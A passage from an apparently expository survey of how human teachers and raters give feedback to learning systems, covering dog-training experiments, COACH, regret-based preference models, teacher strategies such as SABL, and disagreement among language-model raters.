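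Two of the three groups in the dog experiment fit this account. Moving left was better than what the bad dog usually did and worse than what the good dog usually did, and the average feedback was positive for the bad dog and negative for the good one. The dog that had been alright all along does not fit. It always moved left, so moving left was exactly as good as its usual behaviour and had an advantage of zero, yet its trainers gave −18.3 on average. Perhaps they compared it with the good dog in the examples, or lost patience with a dog that kept making the same mistake. A completely fixed standard fits the data no better, since it would have produced the same feedback in every group. People seem to compare the learner's behaviour with both its past behaviour and the best possible behaviour.

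### A learner that expects standards to rise

TAMER always takes the action with the highest predicted feedback, so it can respond wrongly when feedback depends on how the learner has been behaving. Suppose it has learned to predict 10 for staying still and 4 for driving forward. The teacher now considers staying still routine and gives it a 1. TAMER lowers its prediction for staying still towards 1, and once that prediction drops below 4, the robot drives forward, although the teacher has never criticised it for staying still.

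MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They gave it many rapid rewards for staying still in front of a ball, then trained it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for this, and it moved forward.

Their own algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), avoids the failure by treating feedback as an estimate of the advantage. It adapts a standard design in which one part of the program, the actor, chooses actions, while another part, the critic, estimates whether each step went better or worse than expected. The critic's estimate is, on average, equal to the advantage. COACH removes the critic and uses the teacher's feedback instead. After each action it changes the numbers θ that determine its policy by

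Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

where f is the feedback, α is a small constant that sets the speed of learning, π(s, a) is the probability that the learner takes this action, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that raises that probability fastest. Dividing by the probability gives rare actions a larger adjustment, which makes up for how seldom they occur. Positive feedback of any size makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and zero changes nothing. A teacher can therefore stop praising a skill once the robot has learned it, without the robot losing it.

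In a simulated grid world, COACH learned best when the researchers calculated the feedback from the learner's actual advantage. With the same feedback, TAMER made no progress over 100 attempts in 29% of runs. When the feedback depended only on the action, TAMER did slightly better than COACH. Ordinary Q-learning did best when the feedback was a reward for completing the task. Each program worked best with the kind of feedback its designers had assumed, so the comparison can't show which kind people give.

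The physical robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, but its trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used animal trainers' techniques. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends COACH, builds on the idea that human feedback can serve as an unbiased estimate of the advantage. The dog experiment doesn't support such an exact claim, because unbiased feedback would have averaged about zero for the dog whose behaviour never changed.

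### Why a comparison removes the baseline

When a rater chooses between two answers to the same prompt, the learner's usual standard, V, is the same for both. With x for the prompt and a and b for the answers,

A(x, a) − A(x, b) = [Q(x, a) − V(x)] − [Q(x, b) − V(x)] = Q(x, a) − Q(x, b)

The V terms cancel, as does the effect of a generous mood that raises the ratings of both answers equally. Three answers to one prompt might be worth 2, 5 and 9, with one rater used to seeing the worst of them and another used to seeing the best.

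| What the rater is used to | Answer worth 2 | Answer worth 5 | Answer worth 9 | Middle answer's lead over the worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worst answer (V = 2) | 0 | +3 | +7 | 3 |
| The best answer (V = 9) | −7 | −4 | 0 | 3 |

One rater would praise the middle answer and the other would criticise it if they were asked about it alone. If they were asked to choose between it and the worst answer, both would pick the middle answer about 95% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model. The change of sign that MacGlashan and colleagues found with dogs would therefore not appear in the comparison labels.

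The cancellation assumes that a rater's standard moves while the scale stays the same. Someone who reads excellent answers all day may find both answers in a pair hopeless and barely notice the difference between them. If the gap feels like 1.5 instead of 3, this rater picks the better answer 82% of the time. The labels still mostly favor the better answer, but they are noisier, and the reward model learns a smaller difference.

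Experience could also change what raters look for. Once every answer is fluent, they may stop giving credit for fluency and pay more attention to accuracy. This shift changes Q rather than V, so it affects comparisons. It might well be an improvement, but a developer who mixes old and new labels would be training on two different standards.

Raters may have less reason than dog trainers to adjust their standards. The trainer follows one dog, while a rater often doesn't know which model wrote an answer or whether two answers came from the same one. Still, someone who works on the same chatbot for months can notice it getting better, and a regular user certainly can. There is also some evidence that people who label data think about the system they are training. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, cite experiments by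 Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their judgments when they believed a system would learn from them.

### Where the baseline stays in the data

Absolute ratings depend directly on the rater's standard. One rater in the table would give the answer worth 5 a thumbs-up, and the other would give it a thumbs-down. With numerical scores, this dependence does little harm if everyone rates the answers to a given prompt against the same standard, but it does a lot of harm when a developer combines scores from different periods.

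Suppose a chatbot's typical answer is worth 2 in January, and raters score an answer worth 5 at +3. By June the typical answer is worth 8, and raters score an answer worth 7 at −1. A reward model trained on both months learns that the January answer is better by 4 points, when it is worse by 2. Training would push the chatbot back towards the kind of answer it gave in January.

One remedy is to have the June raters rescore some of the January answers. If the answer that got +3 in January now gets −3, the standard has risen by 6 points. Adding 6 to the June scores gives the June answer +5, which puts it ahead of the January answer by the correct margin of 2. Subtracting each month's average score wouldn't fix the problem, since the scores are already relative to what was normal that month, and it would also remove any real improvement that the scores did capture.

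Comparisons from different months can be combined more safely, because the rater's standard cancels out within each one. But if a pair contains one answer from the old model and one from the new, and the rater can tell which is which, the rater may judge each against its own model's past, and those two baselines don't cancel. The old model's answer, worth 5, then seems 3 points better than usual, while the new model's answer, worth 7, seems a point worse than usual, so the rater picks the old one. Developers should hide which model wrote which answer and, where possible, remove obvious differences in format that would reveal it.

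Some developers also ask raters how much better the chosen answer is. The reply may depend on the rater's standard, even when the difference in quality is the same. If two answers are worth 2 and 5, a rater whose standard is 4 would find only the second acceptable and might call it "much better". A rater whose standard is 9 would find both poor and might call the second "slightly better". If the developer trains the reward model to leave a wider gap between answers after a "much better", the scores for the same two answers will depend on who rated them. This is a guess about how people use such labels, but developers could easily test it by giving the same pairs to raters who have been reading weak answers and raters who have been reading strong ones.

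Developers combine data from several versions of a model. In 2022 Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected new comparisons and retrained their models about once a week. In 2023 Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2 in weekly batches and asked raters how strongly they preferred the chosen answer. A shift in raters' standards should have fairly little effect on which answer they choose, but it could have more effect on how strongly they say they prefer it.

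MacGlashan's dog trainers support the idea of rising standards among language model raters only by analogy. Direct evidence would require raters to score the same answers again after spending time with a better model. A fall in average scores wouldn't be enough, because later prompts may be harder. More "about the same" verdicts would also be ambiguous, because raters might have stopped caring about small differences, or a better model might be producing answers that really are closer in quality.

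The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give chatbots are probably the most at risk. These users follow one product over time, judge each answer on its own, and usually know when a new version has come out. If their standards rise, an answer that pleased them last year could get a thumbs-down this year, and a developer who still trains on last year's ratings would favour answers that users no longer like. Re-rating old answers is difficult here because users rate only the answers they receive.

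### Judging what happened or judging the decision

So far each answer has had a fixed value, which is reasonable when the task ends with the answer. In a longer task, such as a conversation or a robot's route, the value of a step also depends on what comes after it, and researchers disagree about how people take this into account.

The usual assumption is the *partial-return* preference model. It assumes that people compare two stretches of behaviour by adding up the rewards within each:

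P(1 preferred to 2) = logistic(total reward of 1 − total reward of 2)

where logistic(z) is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to a gap of z. The alternative is the *regret* preference model, which assumes that people look at how far each decision fell short of the best one available:

P(1 preferred to 2) = logistic(total regret of 2 − total regret of 1)

The regret of a single step is V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), where the stars mean the learner behaves perfectly from then on. Regret is therefore the negative of the advantage, measured against perfect behaviour instead of the learner's usual behaviour.

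The two models can give very different predictions. For example, a robot might lose one point for every step until it reaches a goal. One video shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps directly away. Both videos have a total reward of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that viewers will be split evenly. But each step away wastes a move and requires another to undo it, so the second video has a regret of 4 and the first has none. The regret model predicts that people will prefer the first video 98% of the time, which seems much closer to what people would choose.

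*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compared the two models on preferences people gave in a simulated delivery task. When the researchers split the data into small training sets, the regret model led to near-perfect behaviour more often. With large training sets, both models did well, and the regret model was usually slightly ahead. So the regret model seems to describe people better, but enough data can make up for using the wrong model.

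For single answers from a language model, it hardly matters whether raters judge an answer by its quality or by how far it falls short of the ideal. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) that the two models become identical when both stretches of behaviour start in the same situation, involve no chance events and run to the end of the task. Two answers to one prompt meet these conditions if the exchange ends there. The answers worth 2, 5 and 9 have regrets of 7, 4 and 0, so the middle one still leads the worst by 3.

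Chatbot conversations don't end after one answer, but the usual method trains the model as if each reply were the last, which amounts to setting the discount factor to zero. Knox and colleagues criticise this as an unexplained decision that ignores everything the reply leads to. It makes sense if raters have already considered the consequences, and both the regret model and TAMER are based on the assumption that people do. If raters look only at the text in front of them, a reply that pleases them now but causes trouble three turns later will still score well.

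Adding up the learned scores over a conversation could bring back the loops of praise that trapped Ho's virtual dogs. Under the regret model, the scores should be estimates of the optimal advantage, which is never above zero, so no loop could have a positive total. But comparisons determine scores only up to an added constant, and the estimates contain errors. If the scores come out slightly too high, each step around a loop adds to the total.

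Knox and colleagues tested this in small simulated grid worlds by comparing a learner that added up the scores with one that simply took the highest-scoring action each time. The two performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs, but the differences were systematic. In 73 of those runs, the researchers could predict which learner would do better from whether the best available loop had a positive total score and whether a perfect learner would finish the task.

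### What the rater expects the model to do next

The regret model assumes that people imagine perfect behaviour after the step they are judging. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose instead that people imagine the behaviour they expect from this learner. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for an excellent driver and much worse for a poor one.

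The baseline still cancels in such a comparison, but the options' values can depend on the learner's skill. Suppose the risky option gains 1 if the learner handles the next step well and loses 1 if it doesn't, while the safe option is worth 0. The risky option is then worth 0.6 if the learner has an 80% chance of success, but −0.2 if the chance is 40%. A rater should therefore choose the risky option only if they think the learner is competent.

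Something similar could happen when a rater judges a coding assistant's proposal to rewrite a whole module instead of patching one function. The rewrite may be the better plan if the model is strong, but a weak model may break the program by attempting it. If the assistant improves, the rater's preference should change too, so old comparisons can become wrong even though the rater made no mistake at the time.

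Dandekar and colleagues tested whether such beliefs affect people's choices. They randomly assigned 259 participants to three groups. Before the task, one group watched a simulated car drive safely and overtake a slower car, another saw the car drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and a control group saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving on the same route for the same length of time, but in one the car drove faster and needed more skill to avoid an accident.

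People who had seen the crash chose the cautious driving more often than people who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). Dandekar and colleagues class the difference as small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). In random pairings of one person from each group, the person who saw the crash was more cautious 31 percentage points more often than the person who saw the safe drive. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so there is no clear evidence that either video alone changed people's choices.

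The result also depends on heavy filtering. Only 146 participants passed the attention checks, which asked them to compare normal driving with a crash and with running a red light. The researchers then removed eight more at random to leave 46 in each group. They also kept only the answers that people said they were extremely confident in, because low confidence in online studies often means that people have rushed or lost interest. That may be true, but both filters were applied after people watched the videos, and the videos could have affected who passed the checks or which answers people felt sure about. If so, the remaining groups would no longer be comparable in the way random assignment was meant to ensure. Dandekar and colleagues describe their analysis as conservative, which is fair for the statistical correction they used but not for the filtering.

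Watching a crash might make anyone more cautious about driving in general, so the videos may not have worked by changing beliefs about this particular car. The researchers asked people which skills the car still needed to learn, and had GPT-4 rate how safe each reply made the car sound. The ratings were lower after the crash video, which supports the researchers' explanation that beliefs about the car changed. They didn't report whether the people with the lowest opinion of the car also chose most cautiously.

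### When the right belief gives a worse result

If people do judge a learner by what they expect of it, accurate expectations ought to help. Dandekar and colleagues give a mathematical limit on the harm from wrong ones. In an idealised case with perfectly consistent choices, if a person misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained learner loses at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.9, the loss could be up to ten times the original error, because the learner might keep repeating the same bad decision.

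They also ran a simulation in which an agent crossed a small grid with cliffs. The agent made a certain share of its moves at random, to represent limited ability. A simulated judge gave preferences based on a belief about how large that share was. The table gives the agent's average return after training, where higher is better.

| Random moves the judge expected | Agent with 0% random moves | 10% | 30% | 50% |
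|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

An accurate belief gave the best result for three of the four agents. But the agent with 10% random moves earned a return of 1.47 when the judge knew the truth and 3.11 when the judge expected perfection. The margins of error were about 0.15 and 0.17, so the difference wasn't chance variation between runs. This result contradicts the researchers' hypothesis that performance falls as the judge's belief moves away from the truth.

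A more accurate belief also did not always lead to a better result. When 50% of the agent's moves were random, a judge who expected 10% did worse than one who expected none. The simulation shows that beliefs about ability can matter a great deal, but it only partly supports the idea that making them more accurate improves the result.

Dandekar and colleagues advise developers to tell raters about the model's known limitations and show them examples of its current behaviour before they give preferences. The examples should be representative, including failures, because showing only good ones would steer raters towards a particular answer. They also suggest alternating between collecting preferences and training the model, so that raters see up-to-date examples each time. This changes what raters know about the learner but leaves them to decide how to use that knowledge, unlike training them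 to follow a particular preference model.

According to the theory behind this advice, raters should ideally have in mind the best learner that the coming round of training could produce, but current examples show them a worse one. If the round improves the model a lot, raters who have just watched it fail may prefer plans that are too cautious for the improved model. Short rounds would reduce this problem, because the model would change less between the examples and the end of the round.

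Raters who compare single answers gain little from such examples, since they don't have to predict what the model will do next. If they give scores or thumbs instead, the examples might do harm by resetting the standard they judge against. The advice is more useful for long tasks in which the model acts many times. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, developers have not widely used preferences over several turns in training, so the problem doesn't yet arise in most comparisons. It will matter more if developers start asking raters to judge part of a task before the model has finished the rest.

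## Teachers who use the same signal differently

Two people can agree about what a robot should do and still give it very different feedback. One might praise every correct move and ignore mistakes, while the other responds only to mistakes. A learner that treats both people's feedback the same way will misinterpret at least one of them.

A *feedback strategy* describes when a teacher tends to praise, punish or stay silent. Differences in strategy mostly disappear when raters have to choose between two answers, because they can't stay silent. But raters also want different things from an answer, and their choices reflect those differences without showing which rater wants what.

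### What a teacher's silence means

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, describe SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning), an algorithm that treats silence as evidence. It assumes that after each action the teacher decides whether the action was correct, with a small chance ε of misjudging it, and then decides whether to respond. The teacher stays silent with probability μ⁺ after an action that seems correct and μ⁻ after one that seems wrong. The chance of silence is therefore

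(1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ after a correct action

εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ after an error

Suppose a teacher never misjudges an action, praises 20% of correct actions and punishes 80% of errors. Silence then follows 80% of correct actions and 20% of errors, so it is 4-to-1 evidence that the action was correct. If the teacher instead praises 80% of correct actions and punishes 20% of errors, silence is 4-to-1 evidence of an error.

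If the learner is a dog that can run in four directions and only one is right, each direction starts with a 25% chance of being right. The table shows how these chances change after the dog tries one direction and hears nothing.

| Teacher's habit | Silence after a correct move | Silence after an error | Chance that the move was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises 20%, punishes 80% | 80% | 20% | 57% |
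| Praises 80%, punishes 20% | 20% | 80% | 8% |
| Praises 50%, punishes 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Loftin and colleagues estimated that their volunteers misjudged actions 8.5% of the time, which would reduce the 4-to-1 evidence from silence to about 3-to-1. An explicit "good" from the same teacher would be stronger evidence, at about 11-to-1, but a learner usually gets a lot of silence.

SABL must be given the teacher's strategy in advance, but a second version, I-SABL, infers it. Once explicit feedback has shown the right move in some situations, I-SABL checks how often the teacher stayed silent there after right and wrong moves. It then uses that pattern to interpret silences in situations where the right move is still unknown.

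### Chasing rats out of a field

To test the algorithms, the researchers had volunteers train a cartoon dog to chase rats out of a field. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of twelve points around the edge, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. Volunteers could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing, and they chose when to stop. The dog's moves didn't affect where the next rat appeared, so volunteers had no later consequences to consider, much as in a chat that ends after one answer.

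The first study had 126 volunteers, 71 of whom finished training at least one dog. It compared SABL with two programs that treated feedback as numbers. One ignored silence, as TAMER does, and the other counted silence as a reward of zero. SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for the other two.

In this study SABL also ignored silence, because it assumed that teachers were equally likely to respond to correct and incorrect moves. Its advantage therefore isn't strong support for interpreting silence. The advantage must have come from something else, perhaps from counting only the teacher's last signal for each move, which let people correct a mistaken key press.

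The relevant study is the second, which compared SABL, still ignoring silence, with I-SABL. Of 43 volunteers, 26 finished training at least one dog. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23% (p < 0.01). Many volunteers came from dog-training forums and gave little punishment, so their silences gave I-SABL plenty of information.

Loftin and colleagues classified 227 training sessions from the two studies by whether the teacher responded to more than half of the correct moves and to more than half of the errors. The teacher mainly rewarded correct moves in 125 sessions and responded to both in 93. The teacher mainly punished errors in only 6 sessions and rarely responded in 3. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, by Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, reports the same two studies but gives these figures as numbers of participants.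 They must be sessions, because only 169 people took part.

These proportions depend heavily on who is teaching. In the first study, people with more experience of training dogs were more likely to reward correct moves and ignore errors, which is common advice for real dogs. When Loftin and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk 25 cents, plus a bonus if the dog learned well, 85% of sessions with the dog were balanced and 14% focused on reward. These figures leave out the least careful workers, because the researchers excluded sessions in which the learner got less than half the task right. Replacing the dog with a robot made no significant difference to the strategies. People who rate language models are also paid and follow instructions, so they may resemble these workers more than the volunteers in the first study.

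A learner that misreads a teacher's strategy can do worse than one that ignores the teacher's silence. In a simulation, a learner had to work out which of 192 possible tasks on a grid a teacher had in mind. The table gives the average number of steps it needed.

| Simulated teacher | SABL with the right strategy | I-SABL | SABL ignoring silence | SABL with the opposite strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
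| Mostly praises correct actions | 65 | 69 | 153 | Usually never learned |
| Mostly punishes errors | 51 | 76 | 191 | Usually never learned |

With the opposite strategy, the learner treats each ignored mistake as approved and keeps making it. The simulated teachers followed exactly the model that SABL assumes, so its advantage would probably be smaller with real teachers.

### Other ways in which teachers differ

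In *Modeling Variation in Human Feedback with User Inputs*, Huang, Aronson and Short (2024) describe five ways people's feedback can vary: how often they give it, how late it comes, how strict they are, whether they lean towards praise or criticism, and how accurate they are. They simulated a teacher who trains a taxi to pick up and deliver a passenger on a small map, and changed one of these traits at a time.

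Less frequent, later or less accurate feedback slowed the learning. A bias towards praise or criticism did surprisingly little harm, unless the teacher never criticised at all. Leniency did much more harm, because a teacher who praises second-best moves gives the learner no reason to look for the best one. As the teacher accepted poorer actions, the taxi performed worse, until it could no longer learn the task.

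They also asked people to judge a robot arm that was trying to lower a cup over a small rolling robot. Most of the 22 people whose data they used leaned slightly towards praise, and about half left some actions without feedback. Participants differed more in timing and accuracy than in how strict they were or how much they leaned towards praise.

The strictness result is doubtful, however, because the published formula doesn't separate strict teachers from lenient ones. It averages the rank of the actions a teacher praises (1 for the best, 0 for the worst) with one minus the rank of the actions they punish. With five equally common actions, a teacher who praises only the best one gets a strictness of 0.81, and so does a teacher who praises everything except the worst.

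Afterwards, participants set sliders to make a simulated teacher behave as they thought they had. Their settings for praise and criticism matched their actual behaviour fairly well (a correlation of 0.63). Their settings for delay, accuracy and strictness did not match significantly, though the formula may explain the result for strictness. Asking raters to describe their own habits may therefore not be a reliable way to correct for those habits.

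### Reasonable scores that teach badly

Consistent teachers with the same goal can produce very different learners. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues had 36 people score a robot playing the card game Set. In this version, the robot had to find the only valid group of three among twelve cards. A group is valid if, for each of four features (number, shape, colour and fill), the three cards are all the same or all different.

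After each attempt, participants gave a score from 1 to 10. They could see the correct answer on their own screen, and they nearly always gave a success full marks. They differed in how they scored failures. They gave credit for each card that belonged to the correct group, for each feature on which the three chosen cards followed the rule, or for both. A simple formula based on these two counts reproduced people's scores well. By this formula, 20 people gave significant weight to both counts, nine only to the cards and seven only to the features.

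The researchers then used each person's formula to score 10 million simulated attempts on smaller boards of eight cards, and trained a separate neural network on each set of scores. On new boards, the networks found the correct group 62.9% of the time on average, with individual networks ranging from 3.2% to 100%. Guessing would find it 1.8% of the time. People who knew more about machine learning, or who had played Set before, did not produce significantly better networks.

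Part of the explanation may be that some scores are harder to predict than others. A network can count the features that follow the rule by looking at just the three chosen cards, but it has to solve the whole board to count how many of those cards belong to the correct group. A teacher who rewards "getting closer to the answer" may therefore be giving scores that the network can't predict until it can solve the board.

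The networks learned from perfectly consistent formulas rather than from people, so this experiment doesn't measure how well the participants would have taught. It does show that sensible, consistent feedback isn't always good enough.

### Predicting feedback from the person

If teachers differ in stable ways, knowing who gave a piece of feedback should help predict it. *CHARM* (Fang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 46 people recruited in a university building. Participants answered questions about their personality, education, teaching and experience with robots. They then rated simulated robots assembling nuts and preparing coffee, on a five-point scale from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied".

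A model given only a measure of the robot's performance predicted the exact rating 32.6% of the time. Adding the questionnaire answers raised this to 55.8%. The answers also raised the model's accuracy at predicting whether a rating was positive or negative, from 79.4% to 87.0%.

This doesn't show that personal traits explain how people give feedback. The researchers tested the model on randomly chosen ratings rather than on new people, so it had usually seen many other ratings by the same person. Each person gave about 100 ratings, and the model could have used a distinctive set of questionnaire answers to identify who gave them. The strongest correlation between a trait and the accuracy of someone's feedback was 0.25, for experience with robots. In a sample of 46 people, a correlation that size could easily be due to chance.

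The result is more useful as evidence that people have individual habits. A record of who gave each rating may help a model even if nobody knows which traits matter. Testing on new people would show whether the questionnaire adds anything beyond the rater's identity.

### Comparisons remove silence, and thumbs bring it back

Raters may well have the same habits as the dog trainers, but those habits don't show up in comparisons. A rater who praises freely and one who usually complains will choose the same answer if they have the same taste. A tie option brings back a little of the ambiguity, because one rater may use it for two equally good answers and another for a pair they haven't read properly.

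Silence is also possible with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chatbots, because users don't have to press either. In principle, a developer could interpret their silence as I-SABL does, but many users never think about the buttons at all.

Suppose nine users in ten ignore the buttons, and the tenth has the habits of the first teacher in the example, praising 20% of good answers and punishing 80% of bad ones. Overall, silence follows 98% of good answers and 92% of bad ones. One silence now favors a good answer by only 1.07 to 1, so it would take about 22 to equal a single silence from the first teacher. I-SABL also needs repeated feedback from one person in situations where that person's preference is already known, which a user who votes twice a year doesn't provide.

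Votes can mislead if how users vote is correlated with what they like. Suppose half of a chatbot's users like short answers and vote only to complain, while the other half like long answers and vote only to praise. Long answers then get both thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Short answers get no votes, because the people who like them vote only to complain and the people who dislike them vote only to praise. This is extrapolated from the dog-training studies, but a company with records of individual users could check whether it holds.

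### When raters want different things

Neither comparisons nor scores remove disagreement about what makes an answer good. In Set, for example, one of the robot's attempts might include two cards from the correct group but break the rule on every feature, while another includes none of those cards but follows the rule on three features. Someone who counts only cards will prefer the first attempt, and someone who counts only features will prefer the second, whether they score the attempts or compare them.

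The same thing can happen with the length of an answer. Suppose 60% of raters like short answers and choose the short one 80% of the time, while 40% like long answers and choose the long one 90% of the time. The proportion of all choices that go to the short answer is

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rate of 52% means that the short answer scores only 0.08 higher, which is close to indifference, even though neither group is indifferent. If the model were fitted to each group separately, the short answer would score 1.39 higher for the first group, and the long answer would score 2.20 higher for the second.

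This small lead also depends on who is rating. If the share of raters who like short answers fell from 60% to 57%, the choices would be almost evenly split. At 50%, the short answer would win only 45% of the time, and the developer would train the model to write longer answers even though no rater's preferences had changed.

Training can turn a small difference between two large, opposed groups into a strong habit in the model. In the idealised formula for training with a KL penalty, a model that starts out giving short answers half the time would give them 69% of the time with a penalty weight of 0.1, and 98% of the time with a weight of 0.02.

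Keeping only unanimous verdicts doesn't help much. With three raters drawn at random, this would discard about 75% of these judgments. The short answer would win 56% of the rest, so the remaining data would favour the larger group's preference somewhat more strongly.

### How often raters diverge

Disagreement of this kind seems to be common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two collections of human judgments on language model answers. In MultiPref, four raters compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters scored each answer separately from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a pair as divided if raters favoured different answers and at least one had a strong preference. By this measure, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided, so disagreement appears whether raters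 compare answers or score them separately.

Three of the researchers then read samples of the divided pairs to find out why. A disagreement could have several causes. Length and level of detail played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Format was a factor in 20% and 32%, ambiguous prompts in 20% and 22%, and errors in the answers in only 14% and 24%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects personal taste, not mistakes, which is plausible, but their method can't fully establish it. The raters didn't explain their choices, so the researchers had to infer the causes. Even when one answer was much longer than the other, raters may have disagreed about something other than length. A better test would check whether the same people consistently choose the shorter answer. Without that test, some of the disagreement could come from raters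 whose own choices change over time.

An accurate reward model would give similar scores to two answers that divide raters, as in the 52% example, but the reward models in the study often didn't. One of them, trained on the combined HelpSteer2 scores, put the answers an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed and 1.34 points apart when raters had strong preferences in opposite directions.

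Training on every individual judgment didn't fix this. When raters were divided on one pair of answers and agreed on another, the gap between standard reward models' scores identified the divided pair only 40–49% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. This is probably because a reward model is trained on only a few judgments of any one pair and has to generalise from other pairs. If most raters preferred detail in those pairs, the model may score the more detailed answer much higher here too. Pooling judgments can therefore wrongly suggest that raters share a clear preference, as well as wrongly suggest that they are indifferent.

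Replacing raters with a language model given a standard judging prompt would also hide their disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues tested such a model on the MultiPref pairs, it picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs that divided people and 73.1% of those on which people agreed.

### Keeping the individual judgments

The easiest remedy is to store every judgment with an anonymous code for the rater. Developers often keep only a majority verdict or an average, and no later method can then distinguish a sharply divided group from an indifferent one. The public versions of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 kept only these summaries, so Zhang and colleagues needed help from the datasets' creators to recover the individual judgments. HelpSteer2 had also left out the pairs with the most disagreement.

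With the codes, a developer can sort raters by their choices, much as I-SABL infers a teacher's strategy. In the example with short and long answers, each choice of a short answer multiplies by eight the odds that the rater belongs to the group that likes them, so a single choice raises the probability from 60% to 92%. Real raters differ in many ways and don't fall into two neat groups, so sorting them would take many more judgments, but it should be possible for people who rate hundreds of pairs.

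### Modelling the disagreement

Another approach is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer. Zhang and colleagues trained models to predict an average and a spread, where a wide spread means that people are likely to disagree. These models identified the divided pair 61.5% of the time on MultiPref and 58.2% on HelpSteer2. They also predicted which answer people would choose as accurately as ordinary reward models did.

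An earlier version of this idea, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed in 2023, did worse in the same tests. It identified the divided pair 54.9% and 57.3% of the time, and was much less accurate about which answer people preferred. They had designed it for hidden context, their term for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as a taste for short answers.

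Even 61.5% is not far above guessing, so a developer who removed every pair the model flagged would lose many good ones. A wide spread shows that people disagree, but not who wants what. To give each group the answers it likes, the developer needs separate scores for each group and a way to tell which group a user belongs to. This is easy for length, since a chatbot can offer a setting or follow a request to be brief, but harder for disagreements about when the chatbot should refuse a request.

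### Writing narrower instructions

Developers can also reduce disagreement by telling raters more precisely what to look for. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) studies how much freedom raters have when a developer's principles don't settle which answer is better. It distinguishes *consensus*, where at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other, from *conflict*, where principles favour different answers, and *indifference*, where no principle favours either. Raters have to use their own judgment in the last two cases.

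The researchers applied 21 principles from an earlier project to two public collections of human judgments about safety, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University. For each pair of answers, GPT-4o decided which one each principle favoured, if either. The principles conflicted in only 15–20% of pairs. Where there was a consensus among the principles, the human judgment went against it in 28.9% of Anthropic's pairs and 14.4% of Peking University's.

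Buyl and colleagues call these cases arbitrary, which seems too harsh. The raters had never seen the 21 principles, and Anthropic had deliberately let its raters use their own ideas of what was helpful or harmful. GPT-4o could also have misapplied a principle. When GPT-4o itself chose between the answers, it went against the consensus in less than 1% of pairs in either collection, but this mostly tests whether it agrees with itself. The human figures show that raters weren't following these principles closely, but the study looked at only one overall judgment per pair, so it can't show whether different raters were following different principles.

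More specific principles don't necessarily leave less to the rater's judgment. Buyl and colleagues point out that they can reduce conflict but increase indifference, where no principle favors one response over another. For example, a rule to be helpful may clash with a rule to avoid harm. Replacing the helpfulness rule with one about giving correct opening hours removes the clash, but leaves the rater without guidance for most prompts.

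Instructions should therefore work best for disagreements that are common and easy to describe, such as those about length. A developer could tell raters to prefer the shorter answer when both contain everything the user asked for. If the 40% who like long answers followed this instruction and chose as the other raters do, the proportion choosing the short answer would rise from 52% to 80%. For prompts that could mean more than one thing, raters need to know what the user was trying to do, or be allowed to reward an answer that asks the user what they meant.

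But an instruction only makes the raters agree. If the chatbot's users are divided in the same way, 40% of them will still want longer answers, and the data will no longer show it. Removing this disagreement from the data is good when the instruction corrects a mistake, such as rewarding padding. When the instruction settles a matter of taste, the developer has to decide whose judgment the labels should represent.

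## Tiredness, falling effort and inconsistent labels

Some teachers give a robot less feedback as training goes on. They may be tired, or they may have less to say because the robot now behaves well. Raters get tired too, but they usually have to answer every item, so tiredness would lead them to label carelessly instead of giving fewer labels, and careless labels look the same in the data as careful ones.

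### Feedback that fell and feedback that rose

Users clearly gave less feedback over time to Cobot, a program that joined the conversation in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues let the program act unprompted every few minutes, for example by raising a topic, introducing two users or starting a word game. Users could reward or punish it with typed commands, and a hug also counted as mild praise and a spank as mild punishment. Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 unprompted actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 people.

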